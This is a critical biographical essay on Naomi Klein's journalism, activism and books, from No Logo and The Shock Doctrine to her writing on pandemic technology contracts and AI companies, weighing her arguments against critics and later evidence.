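# Naomi Klein: her career, her books and how she came to write about AI

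## Klein's career in journalism, film and activism

Naomi Klein (born in Montreal in 1970) is a Canadian journalist, author and filmmaker. She became known for *No Logo* (1999), about corporate brands, and *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), about governments that use crises to force through market policies. She now teaches climate justice at the University of British Columbia. Almost everything she has written opposes neoliberalism, the programme of privatisation, deregulation and cuts to taxes and public spending that many governments have adopted since the 1970s. Her early readers came largely from the anti-globalisation movement, a loose alliance of unions, students, environmentalists and other campaigners who protested around 2000 at summits where governments negotiated trade and finance rules.

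Since 2023 Klein has also written against the companies that make generative AI, software trained on large collections of human work to produce text, images, sound or code. In *End Times Fascism* (2026), she and the writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor argue that Silicon Valley billionaires belong to a far-right alliance that expects collapse. She took up the subject after three decades of reporting on corporations, wars and disasters.

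### Books, prizes and posts

- 1999: *No Logo*, which won Canada's National Business Book Award in 2001
- 2002: *Fences and Windows*, a collection of articles and speeches
- 2004: *The Take*, a documentary film; James Aronson Award for Social Justice Journalism, for her reporting on the Iraq war
- 2007: *The Shock Doctrine*, which won the Warwick Prize for Writing in 2009
- 2014: *This Changes Everything*, on capitalism and climate change, which won the Hilary Weston Writers' Trust Prize for Nonfiction
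- 2016: Sydney Peace Prize
- 2017: *No Is Not Enough*, on Donald Trump's first election
- 2018: *The Battle for Paradise*, on Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria; Gloria Steinem chair at Rutgers University, until 2021
- 2019: *On Fire*, on the Green New Deal
- 2021: *How to Change Everything*, for young readers; climate justice post at UBC, from September
- 2023: *Doppelganger*, which won the Women's Prize for Non-Fiction in 2024
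- 2026: *End Times Fascism*, with Astra Taylor

Reference works differ on the publication dates of two of Klein's books. Her UBC staff profile, *Naomi Klein*, dates *No Logo* to 2000, while The Canadian Encyclopedia's entry, *Naomi Klein*, gives 1999. The gap is probably a matter of weeks, since the book reached shops in January 2000 according to Hertel's *Radical Chic*, a magazine profile from the period. The Canadian Encyclopedia's date of 2008 for *The Shock Doctrine* is a mistake, because the archive on Klein's website shows that she was already giving interviews about the book in October 2007.

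### From the student paper to a national column

Klein studied English and philosophy at the University of Toronto. In December 1989 a gunman killed fourteen women at the École Polytechnique in Montreal, and she has said that she could no longer be an apolitical teenager after that. She began writing feminist articles for the student newspaper, *The Varsity*. One of them, "Victim to Victimiser", called on Israel to end its occupation for the sake of its own people, especially its women, as well as the Palestinians. She then received bomb threats at her home. "I thought that's what journalism was," she told Hertel. She later edited the paper.

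She left university without a degree. The Canadian Encyclopedia reports that she left to write a column for *The Globe and Mail*, one of Canada's national dailies, but EBSCO describes an internship there. The internship is more likely, because Hertel places the column after *No Logo*, when the *Globe*'s new editor, Richard Addis, asked to meet her.

Meanwhile, at 23, Klein wrote a cover story for *This Magazine*, a small left-wing publication, complaining that baby boomers had shut her generation out of the Canadian media. At 24 she was the magazine's managing editor. Clive Thompson, who succeeded her, credited her with convincing every writer that their story might be the most important in the country. Another colleague, though, thought the press attention she received made the rest of the staff look like "a bunch of goofballs".

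After she had been there a little over two years, *The Toronto Star* hired her to write a weekly column with a youthful slant. The work depressed her, and she told Hertel that she did not want to spend her life "just being a critic". In 1995 (1996 according to The Canadian Encyclopedia), she went back to the university to finish her degree but again left without one. On campus she noticed students spray-painting advertisements and took this for the beginning of a movement. At the time, people who heard that she was writing about anticorporate activism would ask her what activism she meant. Her research for the book that became *No Logo* took more than four years and included a trip to Indonesia.

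This is the earliest clear case of how Klein works. She notices something first-hand, guesses that it is part of something larger, and then looks for other examples. Here she guessed well, as crowds were protesting outside trade summits by the time the book came out. She joined several of the protests herself.

The book's success brought her the weekly *Globe* column, "Unlabelled", and later regular columns for *The Nation*, an American left-wing magazine, and *The Guardian*. According to her own biography, reproduced in LittleSis' *Naomi Klein has/had a position (Senior Correspondent) at The Intercept*, the New York Times syndicate sold her columns to newspapers around the world. She also kept travelling as a reporter, going to Buenos Aires for the *Financial Times*, Iraq for *Harper's*, China for *Rolling Stone* and the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks for *The Nation*.

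In a 2008 *Rolling Stone* article about China, Klein described how American contractors were helping the country build a surveillance industry, and with it the prototype of a high-tech police state. She was writing about technology firms and their government customers twelve years before "Screen New Deal", her 2020 article on technology contracts in the pandemic.

### Argentina and Iraq

*The Take* is a documentary about workers in Buenos Aires who form a co-operative and take over the abandoned auto-parts factory where they used to work. It is set after Argentina's 2001 economic collapse, with a presidential election between Néstor Kirchner and Carlos Menem in the background. Klein made the film with her husband, Avi Lewis, then a television journalist. The National Film Board of Canada's catalogue entry, *The Take*, lists him as director, her as writer and both among the producers. Lewis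 says in *Resolutely Hopeful* that they spent six months in the country and shot 350 hours of footage. The film premiered at the Venice Film Festival and was released in cinemas in North America and Europe. It sides openly with the workers, and Martin's admiring review, *The Take*, called it documentary-making in a "consciousness-raising mode".

Klein was filming on the roof of an occupied factory when the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. She told the magazine *Red Pepper* four years later that Argentines around her said this "is what happened to us", meaning that market reforms had been imposed on Latin America by force and were now being imposed on the Middle East in the same way. She called that moment the root of *The Shock Doctrine*. She already had the outline of her explanation when she went to Baghdad a year later to see whether it fitted.

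*Baghdad Year Zero* (Klein, 2004), her report on the trip, appeared in *Harper's* that September. She had prepared for almost a year by going to trade shows on rebuilding Iraq, reading the laws of the occupation, meeting contractors at their American offices and interviewing officials in Washington. She argued that the Bush administration did have a plan for Iraq after the war, contrary to a common complaint, and that the plan was to turn the country into a model free market very quickly.

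Paul Bremer, who ran the occupation of Iraq from May 2003, dismissed 500,000 state employees, removed all tariffs, and in June announced the sale of 200 state-owned companies. In September, his Order 37 cut corporate tax from roughly 40 per cent to a flat 15. Order 39 let foreigners own all of any Iraqi asset outside natural resources, take out all their profits untaxed, and sign contracts lasting forty years. Klein compared the programme to Chile's after General Pinochet's coup in 1973. Economists call such sudden reform "shock therapy", and its logic, as she described it, is that people busy surviving a war or a coup will not have the energy to object.

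She then visited one of the state companies that Bremer wanted to sell, a maker of cooking oil and soap. The machines ran for only a couple of hours a day and when visitors came. An old man was trimming plastic bottle caps by hand because no spare parts had arrived from Germany since sanctions began. A security guard named Mahmud slipped her translator a note and later told her the full story. A new manager had discussed a sale that would put two thirds of the workers out of a job. Seventeen workers had marched into his office, and a fight had ended with a shooting and a stabbing. Mahmud said that if the sale went ahead, the workers would burn the factory down or blow themselves up inside it.

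By Klein's own account, the shock did not work. Iraqis resisted, and ministers whom the Americans had appointed refused to take part in the sales. Investors stayed away, partly because the Hague and Geneva conventions bar an occupying power from selling a country's assets, so a later Iraqi government might take back whatever they bought. To her credit, Klein reported all of this even though it cut against the theory she was describing. Her pattern is therefore a better guide to what planners intend than to what they achieve.

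Her second claim, that the reforms fed the insurgency, is less well supported. She cited an Iraqi business leader and a minister who believed it, and she compared American losses in Bremer's first four months (109 dead, 570 wounded) with those in the next four (195 dead, 1,633 wounded). But an insurgency can grow for many reasons in eight months. Most of the 500,000 people Bremer dismissed were soldiers, so one cannot use these figures to separate the effect of market reform from that of sending an army home without pay. The evidence from the soap factory is also ambiguous. Gunmen had killed its previous manager, and Mahmud was sure he had died for opposing the sale, while press reports had guessed that he was killed for supporting it. Klein reported both explanations but could not establish which was right.

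In *Naomi Klein chronicles Iraqi reconstruction in "Baghdad Year Zero"*, White classed most of Klein's article as "analysis and polemics", with few scenes. He also noted that much of its language is religious. Klein wrote that the war's planners pictured the invasion "as a kind of Rapture", in which destruction would clear the ground for a new country. Twenty-two years later, she and Taylor centred a book on people who welcome the end of the world.

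Writers disagreed early on about Klein's method. The historian Greg Grandin, who interviewed her in 2007, valued the way she connects free-market policy with war, subjects that other reporters cover separately. Jonathan Chait, in a review excerpted in The New Republic's *Best Of Tnr 2008*, thought she made thirty years of history repeat a single pattern. Both were describing the same habit. It leads her to ask good questions when she reports from a new place, about who stands to gain from the emergency and what they had prepared beforehand, but she risks assuming the answers before she arrives.

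### The Intercept

Klein joined The Intercept, an American investigative news site, as senior correspondent in February 2017, a few weeks after Donald Trump first took office. In the announcement (The Intercept, 2017), she said she would cover "the shock of the Trump victory" and the ways in which people were already exploiting it for profit. The editors had hired her to pursue this thesis, and they praised her skill at exposing "disaster capitalists", her term for people who make private profit from disasters and the rebuilding afterwards.

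Besides writing articles for The Intercept, Klein was executive producer of two short films that the site and its parent company released. The first, released in 2019, was made with the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Klein also published "Screen New Deal" at The Intercept.

### Taking part in politics

"I've always believed that writing is part of activism," Klein told *The Guardian* in 2000, according to EBSCO. At the time, she mostly meant that arguments change minds. She told Hertel she was a populariser, better at finding evidence and building a case than at telling people what to do next.

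Klein helped write the Leap Manifesto, a 2015 call to move Canada off fossil fuels and restructure its economy, and co-founded The Leap, an organisation to promote it. She also sat on the board of 350.org, an international campaign against fossil fuels. Type Investigations' *Naomi Klein*, written after she joined The Intercept, still lists her as a board member. She endorsed Bernie Sanders for president of the United States and spoke at one of his rallies. SourceWatch's *Naomi Klein* quotes a post in which she said she had never formally endorsed a presidential candidate before. In 2025 she canvassed for Zohran Mamdani in the New York mayoral race.

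Many news organisations would forbid their political reporters to do any of this. Klein does it publicly and under her own name, so readers can see that she is not a neutral observer. Order 39 is real regardless of her involvement, and others can check the laws, contracts and named witnesses she cites. Her involvement matters more for which cases she picks and how readily she moves from "these people profited" to "this is why it happened". When she writes about the climate movement, she is describing organisations that she helped to found or run.

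Klein's husband, Avi Lewis, won the leadership of the federal New Democratic Party (NDP), Canada's main social democratic party, on 29 March 2026 (Avi Lewis Campaign, *Lewis for Leader*). Klein had supported his campaign, and when she criticises the Canadian government she is now also criticising his political opponents. The NDP had done very badly in the 2025 election, and Lewis was still rebuilding it in mid-November, according to Meggs (2026) in *Avi Lewis and the NDP's Long, Long March to Victory*. He has no seat in the House of Commons, and Baxter (2026) reported in *Lewis says he won't run for office until the NDP is 'ready'* that he would not seek one until the party could fight a general election.

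## The arguments of No Logo, The Shock Doctrine and This Changes Everything

### No Logo

Klein argued that in the 1990s the most admired companies stopped thinking of themselves as makers of things. They sold a brand, meaning an image and an identity, and paid contractors to make the goods that carried it. In *How Corporate Branding has Taken Over America*, Klein (2010) summed up their belief as "corporations should produce brands, not products".

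*No Logo* argues that a brand needs constant spending on sponsorship, advertising and shops. A company can raise its prices only so far, so it has to save the money elsewhere, and Klein found companies saving it on production. Firms that had once accepted a price of twice what their goods cost to make were looking for factories cheap enough to let them charge five times the cost. Levi Strauss laid off 16,310 workers in two years while spending a rumoured $90 million on one advertising campaign. Sara Lee, which owned Hanes and Wonderbra, was already making healthy profits when it announced that it would sell thirteen factories to contractors and double its advertising, and its share price rose 15 per cent.

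Contracting out also lets the brand's owner deny responsibility for the workers who make its products. "We don't employ anyone in Haiti," a Disney spokesman told a reporter who asked about a plant there that made Disney clothes.

Nike was Klein's main example, because it owned none of its factories and other companies were copying it. "There is no value in making things any more," she quotes its founder, Phil Knight, as saying. In September 1997 she went to see where products were made, in Cavite, a walled export zone in the Philippines with 207 factories and about 50,000 workers. Companies there paid no income or property tax for their first five years, and the town's police could not enter. The mayor told her that firms closed and reopened under new names to keep the exemption. She sneaked in with a laid-off electronics worker and saw Nike shoes piled behind a fence, though the name on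 the building was Philips and there was no Nike logo anywhere.

Klein showed clearly that well-known companies had distanced themselves from the people who made their goods, but it is less clear that branding was the reason. Tom Mertes, in a mostly admiring review for the *New Left Review*, thought she gave too little weight to competition and noted that few of the world's largest corporations were "brandmasters" of the kind she described. Her own reporting supports him, since Wal-Mart sold on price and used the same sort of factory, which suggests that companies wanted cheap labour even without an expensive image.

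She was also too pessimistic about the zones. She acknowledged that wages had risen in South Korea and Taiwan under the same model, but argued that with seventy countries now competing for the work, the zones would remain low-wage ghettos "with no end in sight". By her count, 18 million of the world's 27 million zone workers were in China, where factory wages rose several-fold over the next two decades.

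Nike posted a point-by-point rebuttal of *No Logo*'s claims about its labour practices on its website. One of Klein's charges, which a University of New Mexico case study repeats, was that the company abandons countries once they begin to improve pay and workers' rights. Nike's broader defence in those years was that it inspected its contractors. *Where can you get the facts on our labor practices?* (1999), a Nike newspaper advertisement, invited sceptics to apply for ten places on a team of factory monitors. *UNC Students Should Know Nike Has Strict Labor Standards* (2001), a letter in The Daily Tar Heel, assured students that their university's sportswear came from regularly monitored factories.

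Inspections did not always lead to better conditions, which weakens this defence. Klein recounts that Ernst & Young found widespread violations at a Vietnamese factory it inspected for Nike, and that the public learned of them only because a researcher, Dara O'Rourke, leaked the report. Critics later sued Nike, arguing that its statements about its factories were false advertising. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Nike defends claims of sweatshop labour and false advertising*, the company asked the US Supreme Court to protect the statements as free speech. The court sent the case back in 2003 without deciding that question, and Nike settled.

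Sameena Ahmad argued against Klein in "Pro Logo", a cover story in *The Economist* in September 2001. Ahmad's argument was that a famous name makes a company easier to hold to account, because it has more to lose from a scandal. When the two debated in New York a year later, People's World, a left-wing newspaper, reported Ahmad's figure that 41 of the 74 top brands had lost value, which suggests that brands are less powerful than Klein made them sound.

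In *Naomi Responds to the Economist Cover*, Klein (2001) first complained that *The Economist* had misquoted her by printing her phrase about "a fascist state where we all salute the logo" without the sentences that followed, in which she rejected that picture. She then mocked the idea that people could end corporate abuses "simply by shopping for better brands". *Naomi Responds to the Economist* (Klein, 2002) explains that she took all her figures for the debate from the magazine itself, including its report that fewer than a third of Shell's development projects in the places where it drilled had succeeded. This was a good debating tactic, but some of the figures do not support her case as she intended. She cited a report that the number of people in dire poverty had stayed at about 1.2 billion since 1987, but the world's population had grown by roughly a billion in that time, so the share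 of people who were poor had fallen.

Nike's own record is a better test, and it gives both sides some support, because pressure on the brand improved factory safety much more readily than wages. In May 1998, after years of protest, Knight promised cleaner air in the factories and a minimum age of eighteen in the shoe plants. O'Rourke went back to the Vietnamese factory and found that workers' exposure to toxic chemicals had dropped significantly, which is consistent with Ahmad's argument. But in Indonesia the currency had collapsed, and the campaign group Global Exchange calculated that workers' pay had fallen from $2.47 to 80 cents a day. It asked Nike to double their wages, which would have cost $20 million a year, the same amount the company paid Michael Jordan for his endorsement. Nike gave smaller rises, which by Klein's reckoning left pay worth about half what it had been before the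 crisis.

It also reaches only the companies campaigners choose. Adidas had copied Nike's use of contractors, and its sales rose 42 per cent in the quarter when Nike's slumped. Klein offered this as evidence that the protests were hurting Nike, since the market for trainers was obviously healthy. If she was right, shoppers were punishing one company by buying from another that worked the same way. She saw this problem in the boycott of Shell over Nigeria, and wrote that Chevron had "undoubtedly benefited" from it.

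Potter (2010), in *The Revenge of the Brands*, argued that the activists had won and that Klein could not admit it. He said companies had cleaned up their practices, fair trade and organic goods were mainstream, and marketers had learned from *No Logo* that customers wanted authenticity. He thought she was unhappy because she had wanted to change the whole economic system. He is right about her aim, but she had stated it in the book. She warned there that consumer politics could become a private substitute for democratic government, and a fair trade label does not give workers in Cavite a union.

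By 2010 Klein was applying the term "hollow corporation" to the American state. She wrote that the Bush administration had hired contractors to guard borders, respond to disasters and even fight in Iraq, and had kept little for itself except the brand. *The Shock Doctrine* is about this market for private contractors in emergencies.

### The Shock Doctrine

The shock doctrine is Klein's name for using a crisis to push through market policies that voters would otherwise resist. A war, coup, crash or flood first leaves people disoriented. Officials then quickly enact a programme that economists or lobbyists had already prepared. By the time the public recovers, the change is very hard to reverse. Klein calls the business side of this "disaster capitalism".

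Klein built the theory in The Shock Doctrine around Milton Friedman, the Chicago economist who did much to popularise free-market reform. Friedman had written that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". Klein read this as a plan of action. It also fairly describes how any political movement out of power, including Klein's own, gets a chance to put its ideas into practice.

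New Orleans is her clearest case. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005 and scattered its residents across the country. That December, Friedman, then 93, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the ruin of the schools was a tragedy but also an opportunity to reform them radically. Louisiana had already taken control of most of them. By Klein's count, the local school board ran 123 schools before the storm, and the city had seven charter schools, which are publicly funded but privately run. Within about nineteen months, the board ran four schools and the city had 31 charters. The board had also dismissed its teachers, who lost their union contract.

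All three steps are there, and the policy lasted. By 2019 every public school in the city was a charter, and the district did not open a new school of its own until 2024.

The New Orleans school reforms produced better results than Klein's readers would have expected. The economists Douglas Harris and Matthew Larsen compared the city with other Louisiana districts damaged by the 2005 hurricanes, to separate the effect of the reforms from that of the storm. In 2018 they reported that the reforms had raised average test scores by 11 to 16 percentile points and college entry by 8 to 15 percentage points. Spending per pupil also rose by about 13 per cent relative to similar districts, so private management may not explain all of the gains. Teachers bore much of the harm, and the Black share of the teaching workforce fell from 71 per cent before Katrina to 49 per cent by 2014.

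None of this refutes Klein's account of how the change happened, and parents living in other states did have little say in it. But she presented the episode as a land grab, and it did many of the city's children some good. *The Shock Doctrine* barely allows for the possibility that a policy can be undemocratic in origin and still work.

Klein's theory in *The Shock Doctrine* covers both people who exploit a crisis, such as Hurricane Katrina, and people who cause one, and she moves between the two too easily. Chile is the strongest case of a deliberate shock, since the generals who overthrew the government in 1973 soon turned to Chicago-trained economists who had a programme ready. The Falklands War of 1982 also revived Margaret Thatcher's popularity and made her later privatisations easier, but Argentina's military rulers started it. The economist Tyler Cowen, who reviewed the book for *The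 New York Sun*, accused Klein of suggesting that Thatcher had created the crisis. On Iraq, Klein's reporting from Baghdad had shown what the occupiers did with their power, but it is weaker evidence of why they invaded.

Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate and former chief economist of the World Bank, reviewed *The Shock Doctrine* for *The New York Times* in 2007. He was sympathetic, and thought "the case against these policies is even stronger than the one Klein makes", but he objected to the book's opening comparison between economic shock therapy and the experiments of Ewen Cameron, a psychiatrist who tried to wipe patients' minds with electric shocks in research partly funded by the CIA. Stiglitz called the parallel "overdramatic and unconvincing". The metaphor persuades readers that a country under stress behaves like a patient under electric shock without giving them any evidence, and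 by Klein's own account Iraqis did not become passive.

Johan Norberg of the libertarian Cato Institute was far more hostile, calling the analysis in The Shock Doctrine "hopelessly flawed at virtually every level". His best example was China. Klein had treated the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square as the shock that cleared the way for market reform, but Norberg answered that the crackdown had stalled reform for years. The dates favour him, because Klein's theory is that reforms are pushed through quickly after a shock, and Deng Xiaoping had to relaunch the programme in 1992, three years after the massacre.

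Klein replied on her website in 2008, accusing Norberg of attacking a straw man by pretending that her book was about Friedman alone, when its subject was a "multifaceted ideological trend". The complaint is reasonable, although she had given Friedman the leading role. Norberg retorted that she had defended only one of the central claims he had criticised, and that her new figures undermined that claim.

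In the *London Review of Books*, Stephen Holmes made what is probably the most serious objection to *The Shock Doctrine*, that Klein conflates free-market orthodoxy with predatory corporate behaviour. An American contractor in Iraq that wins work without competitive bidding, at the taxpayer's expense, depends on the state, and a strict follower of Friedman ought to be appalled. Klein argues in the book that the theory and the plunder occur together so often that the difference hardly matters in practice. But it does matter for the remedy, because competitive tendering and honest audits would stop much of the profiteering while leaving the market reforms in place. Her later work on technology firms and pandemic contracts fits her argument about profiteering much better than her argument about Friedman's ideas.

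The Shock Doctrine is also weak on Venezuela. Near the end, Klein praises Hugo Chávez's government for its workers' co-operatives and describes the country as relatively sheltered from economic shocks. The sociologist Todd Gitlin, who thought her overall argument more right than wrong, called her a romantic on this subject. Much of the book warns about leaders who change an economy faster than the public can object. Yet early in 2007, the year it came out, Venezuela's legislature let Chávez rule by decree for eighteen months, and he used the power to nationalise large parts of the economy. Venezuela's dependence on oil also left it very exposed when prices fell in 2014. The economy collapsed, and millions of people emigrated.

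### This Changes Everything

In *This Changes Everything*, Klein wanted the left to be ready with a programme for the crisis of global warming, as free-market advocates had been for the crises described in *The Shock Doctrine*. Her central claim is that governments could not cut emissions fast enough while they held to neoliberal policy, and that this, more than ignorance or a lack of technology, explains why they had done so little.

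In *This Changes Everything*, Klein identifies three obstacles to action on climate change. Privatisation leaves electricity grids and railways in the hands of owners who answer to shareholders, so a government that wants to rebuild them has to pay those owners or persuade them. Deregulation, which for Klein includes trade agreements, takes away governments' power to tell companies what they may burn or must buy. Low taxes and spending cuts leave no public money for new infrastructure. Klein thinks it was terrible luck that scientists warned governments about global warming in the late 1980s, just as these policies were becoming dominant around the world.

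The argument of *This Changes Everything* also depends on how fast emissions must fall. Klein relied on climate scientists who calculated that, after two decades of delay, rich countries needed to cut emissions by 8 to 10 per cent a year. A gradually rising carbon tax might have been enough in 1990, but by 2014 she thought only planning and heavy public investment would cut emissions fast enough.

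Her best example is Ontario, which in 2009 offered generous prices for renewable power on condition that a share of the equipment was made locally. The policy won the support of workers who had lost factory jobs. Japan and the European Union complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled against the local-content condition. Investment dried up, and Klein met a solar manufacturer in Toronto whose business was suffering as a result.

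This does show a trade rule getting in the way of a climate policy, but only by stopping Ontario from insisting on Ontario-made panels. The province could still pay for solar power, and imported panels would have cut emissions just as well for less money. Klein would reply that the jobs made the policy popular, and that a climate programme without loyal public support will not survive the next election. That is plausible, but it is a claim about politics, and it is weaker than the claim in her subtitle that capitalism and the climate are at war.

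Mark Jaccard, a Canadian energy economist, argued in a 2020 book that every success so far in reducing emissions has come in a mixed capitalist economy, through regulation and carbon pricing. There may be good reasons to replace capitalism, but he thought Klein had mistaken her preferred route for the only one. In *Monthly Review*, a socialist magazine, John Bellamy Foster and Brett Clark defended her against such "liberal critics", arguing that after so much delay, only an ecological revolution would be enough. Much of this disagreement comes from Klein's wording. Her three obstacles are policies that governments adopted after about 1980 and could drop without abandoning capitalism.

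Elizabeth Kolbert, who writes about climate for *The New Yorker*, criticized *This Changes Everything* from the other direction in *The New York Review of Books* in December 2014. She measured it against a Swiss proposal that each person should live on 2,000 watts of continuous power, about a sixth of what an American used. She wrote that people turn away when they hear this would mean giving up flights, air conditioning and the family car. She thought Klein had avoided telling them so and had offered a hopeful fable instead. Klein objected in a published exchange that she had dealt with the need to consume less. The book does ask the richest fifth of humanity to cut back, and it suggests the 1970s as a rough guide to how they might live. But Kolbert had a point, because Klein spends far more pages on what people would gain, such as better transport and steadier jobs, than on what they would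 have to give up.

Since then solar power has become so cheap that in many countries a new solar farm is now the cheapest source of electricity. The world's solar capacity grew from about 180 gigawatts at the end of 2014 to more than 1,800 ten years later. Private companies built most of this, and trade carried Chinese panels around the world, including to places that could never have afforded to make their own. Markets did more than Klein expected, which weakens her thesis.

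Cheap solar power is only partly a victory for the free market. German subsidies created the early demand for panels, and Chinese state support built the factories that made them cheap. Neoliberals would have opposed industrial policy on this scale, which is close to what Klein was asking for. Cheap solar also does not close coal plants by itself. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were higher in 2024 than when *This Changes Everything* came out, because demand for energy grew and much of the new power added to the old instead of replacing it. To retire the old plants early, governments have to overrule or compensate the companies that own them. On this point, Klein's argument about privatisation and regulation has held up much better than her pessimism about what markets can build.

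## From pandemic technology contracts to digital doubles and a first column on AI

### Surveillance in China

Klein came to technology companies through their government contracts. In 2008 an editor at *Rolling Stone* asked her where China fitted into *The Shock Doctrine*, and she said he should send someone to Shenzhen, a manufacturing city in southern China, to look at its security industry. He sent her, she told Dickinson in *Under Surveillance* (2008).

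In *China's All-Seeing Eye* (Klein, 2008), she reported that Shenzhen had gained some 200,000 surveillance cameras in two years, and that security executives expected to install as many as two million within another three years. She worried more about Golden Shield, a national programme to link the cameras with phone and internet monitoring, identity cards and a photograph of every person in the country.

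Klein's best find was that Yao Ruoguang, who ran a photography business in Guangzhou, had paid $20,000 for a licence to use software from L-1 Identity Solutions, a large American defence contractor. Yao was preparing for a police ministry test in which his system had to match a face against ten million others in one second. When Klein rang L-1, a vice-president told her that it had no relationships in China at all. Twenty minutes later she rang back and said that L-1 had sold testing kits to Yao's company and to others. Congress had banned the export of crime-control equipment to China after the 1989 massacre, and the rules, as the Commerce Department explained them to Klein, seemed to cover the sale. Yao thought he had found a loophole, because the list of banned goods mentioned fingerprints but not faces.

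L-1's software came out of research that the Pentagon had been funding since 1994, so taxpayers had helped pay for a product that a private company owned and a foreign police force was about to use. "The homeland security economy is not a free market," Klein told Dickinson. She was now distinguishing free-market doctrine from companies that depend on government money, a distinction Stephen Holmes had accused *The Shock Doctrine* of blurring. She also warned that China's system was ready for export, and Chinese manufacturers did become the world's largest suppliers of surveillance cameras.

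### Teaching at Rutgers

Ten years later, a university post made technology part of Klein's regular work. Rutgers University, in New Jersey, chose her as the first holder of the Gloria Steinem chair in media, culture and feminist studies, named after the American feminist and journalist. The university announced that her subjects would include the "complex relationships among new media technologies, market forces, democracy" and social movements. Cramer writes in *Rutgers Launches Search for Next Gloria Steinem Endowed Chair* that Klein taught five undergraduate seminars between 2018 and 2021 and brought activists and scholars to the campus for 23 public events.

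In one of her courses, "The Corporate Self", Klein returned to a claim she had treated as a joke in *No Logo*, that everyone would one day be a brand. Management consultants were saying this in the 1990s, and Klein thought it was silly because people who were not famous had no way to advertise themselves. By 2018 she was teaching students who had grown up with social media and had learned as teenagers to ask how a future employer would see each post. They explained to her that a "finsta" was a second, more private Instagram account. She assigned them Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, on how technology companies profit from data about people's behaviour, before it was published.

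Klein described the course in *How the Mirror World Distorts Our Reality*, an interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. "I don't think it's the tech that matters," she said. She thought the business model mattered, because under it friendships and political organising had moved onto private property, which she called the final frontier of privatisation. Her argument explains why companies collect so much data. It explains less convincingly why people treat each other so badly online, because Usenet, a discussion network that nobody owned, was notorious for vicious quarrels long before Facebook existed.

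### The Screen New Deal

On 6 May 2020, with New York in lockdown, Governor Andrew Cuomo announced that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, would lead a commission on how the state should work after the pandemic. Schmidt said it would start with broadband, remote learning and telehealth (medical appointments by video or phone). A day earlier, Cuomo had announced an education partnership with the Gates Foundation and asked why the state needed "all these physical classrooms" when it had so much technology.

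Klein responded two days later with *Screen New Deal* (2020), an essay in The Intercept. The title was her name for plans to make pandemic-era remote services permanent through public contracts with technology firms. She called the plans a "Pandemic Shock Doctrine", and to support that label she had to show that they predated the pandemic.

Klein had good evidence. Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, and a privacy group had used freedom of information law to obtain a presentation the commission gave in May 2019. Its slides warned that China was pulling ahead in AI for medical diagnosis, driverless vehicles and cashless payment. They attributed this to China's lighter regulation and its government's support for surveillance, which one slide called "a killer application for deep learning".

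In February 2020 Schmidt made the case publicly in *The New York Times*, asking for double the research money and for "unprecedented partnerships between government and industry". He cited competition with China and did not mention health. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic two weeks later. By the end of March he was writing in *The Wall Street Journal* that the virus showed the need for remote learning, cloud computing and 5G networks, and in April he called the school closures "a massive experiment in remote learning". He still owned more than $5.3 billion of shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company.

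The dates support Klein's main point that Schmidt had found a new reason for spending he already wanted, but she overstated what he wanted. In *Screen New Deal*, an interview with the left-wing American news programme Democracy Now!, she said his message was that the United States needed "a China-style surveillance state". Neither the slides nor the article she quotes proposes watching Americans as China watches its citizens. The slides are about why China was ahead, and in the article Schmidt asks for research funding.

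Klein wrote that the technology was "most certainly a key part" of protecting public health, and that tracking apps had a role if they came with proper privacy protections, but she objected to private control. She asked whether the public should own the networks if it was paying for them, and whether the internet should be a non-profit public utility. She also wanted governments to consider spending the money on people. For instance, schools could hire twice as many teachers and halve class sizes, and nurses could visit patients at home.

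Her gloomiest prediction was that spending on the new technology would lead to "mass teacher layoffs and hospital closures". The federal government was refusing to rescue states and cities, so she thought they could pay for people or machines but not both. She turned out to be wrong because Congress gave state and local governments $350 billion in March 2021, and schools received about $190 billion during the pandemic. By 2024 public schools employed more people than before the pandemic, although they were teaching fewer children. Rural hospital closures fell sharply in 2021 while the relief money lasted.

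Remote schooling did not last either. New York City did not even offer it as an option when schools opened in September 2021. Klein had heard one reason during her Democracy Now! interview, when co-host Juan González, who also taught at Rutgers, told her that his students had surveyed several hundred others and 85 per cent said they found it much harder to concentrate online. She took this as evidence of the harm that remote learning would do, but it was also a sign that families would not put up with it.

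Two of the services she wrote about have lasted. Telehealth is far more common than it was in 2019, partly because Congress kept extending the emergency rules under which Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, pays for it. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and the biggest operator, Waymo, belongs to Alphabet. But Waymo grew by selling rides to the public and didn't need an emergency contract. By its own figures, its cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers are, whereas Klein had written of driverless cars "mowing down pedestrians".

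The pandemic could also stop such projects. Alphabet's plan for a "smart city" full of sensors on the Toronto waterfront had faced opposition from residents for two years, and Klein cited it as an example of democracy getting in Silicon Valley's way. Alphabet's subsidiary dropped the plan the day before her essay came out, blaming the economic uncertainty caused by the virus. In New York, a 2021 law required internet companies to offer poor households a connection for $15 a month, and the industry fought it in court for more than three years. The law was closer to Klein's idea of a public utility than to anything she had feared from Cuomo.

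Klein's essay holds up best in its account of the programme Schmidt was already promoting before the pandemic. Government spending on AI kept growing after the lockdowns ended, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. Officials again justified the spending by competition with China, so Schmidt's side did not really need the pandemic to make its case. Klein was right about the partnership between government and the technology companies, but she put too much weight on the shock of the pandemic. She has kept her argument about contracting out, and in Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026) she described AI as the last stage of fifty years of outsourcing by the state, "the outsourcing of thinking".

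### Doppelganger

In November 2011 Klein was in a public toilet near Wall Street when she heard two women complaining that Naomi Klein did not understand their demands. The women were marching with Occupy Wall Street, the protest camp against economic inequality, and had confused her with Naomi Wolf, the author of *The Beauty Myth*. Wolf had surveyed some activists online and drawn up a list of demands, although the movement had deliberately issued none. Police arrested her outside a black-tie party where she had tried to hand the list to Governor Cuomo.

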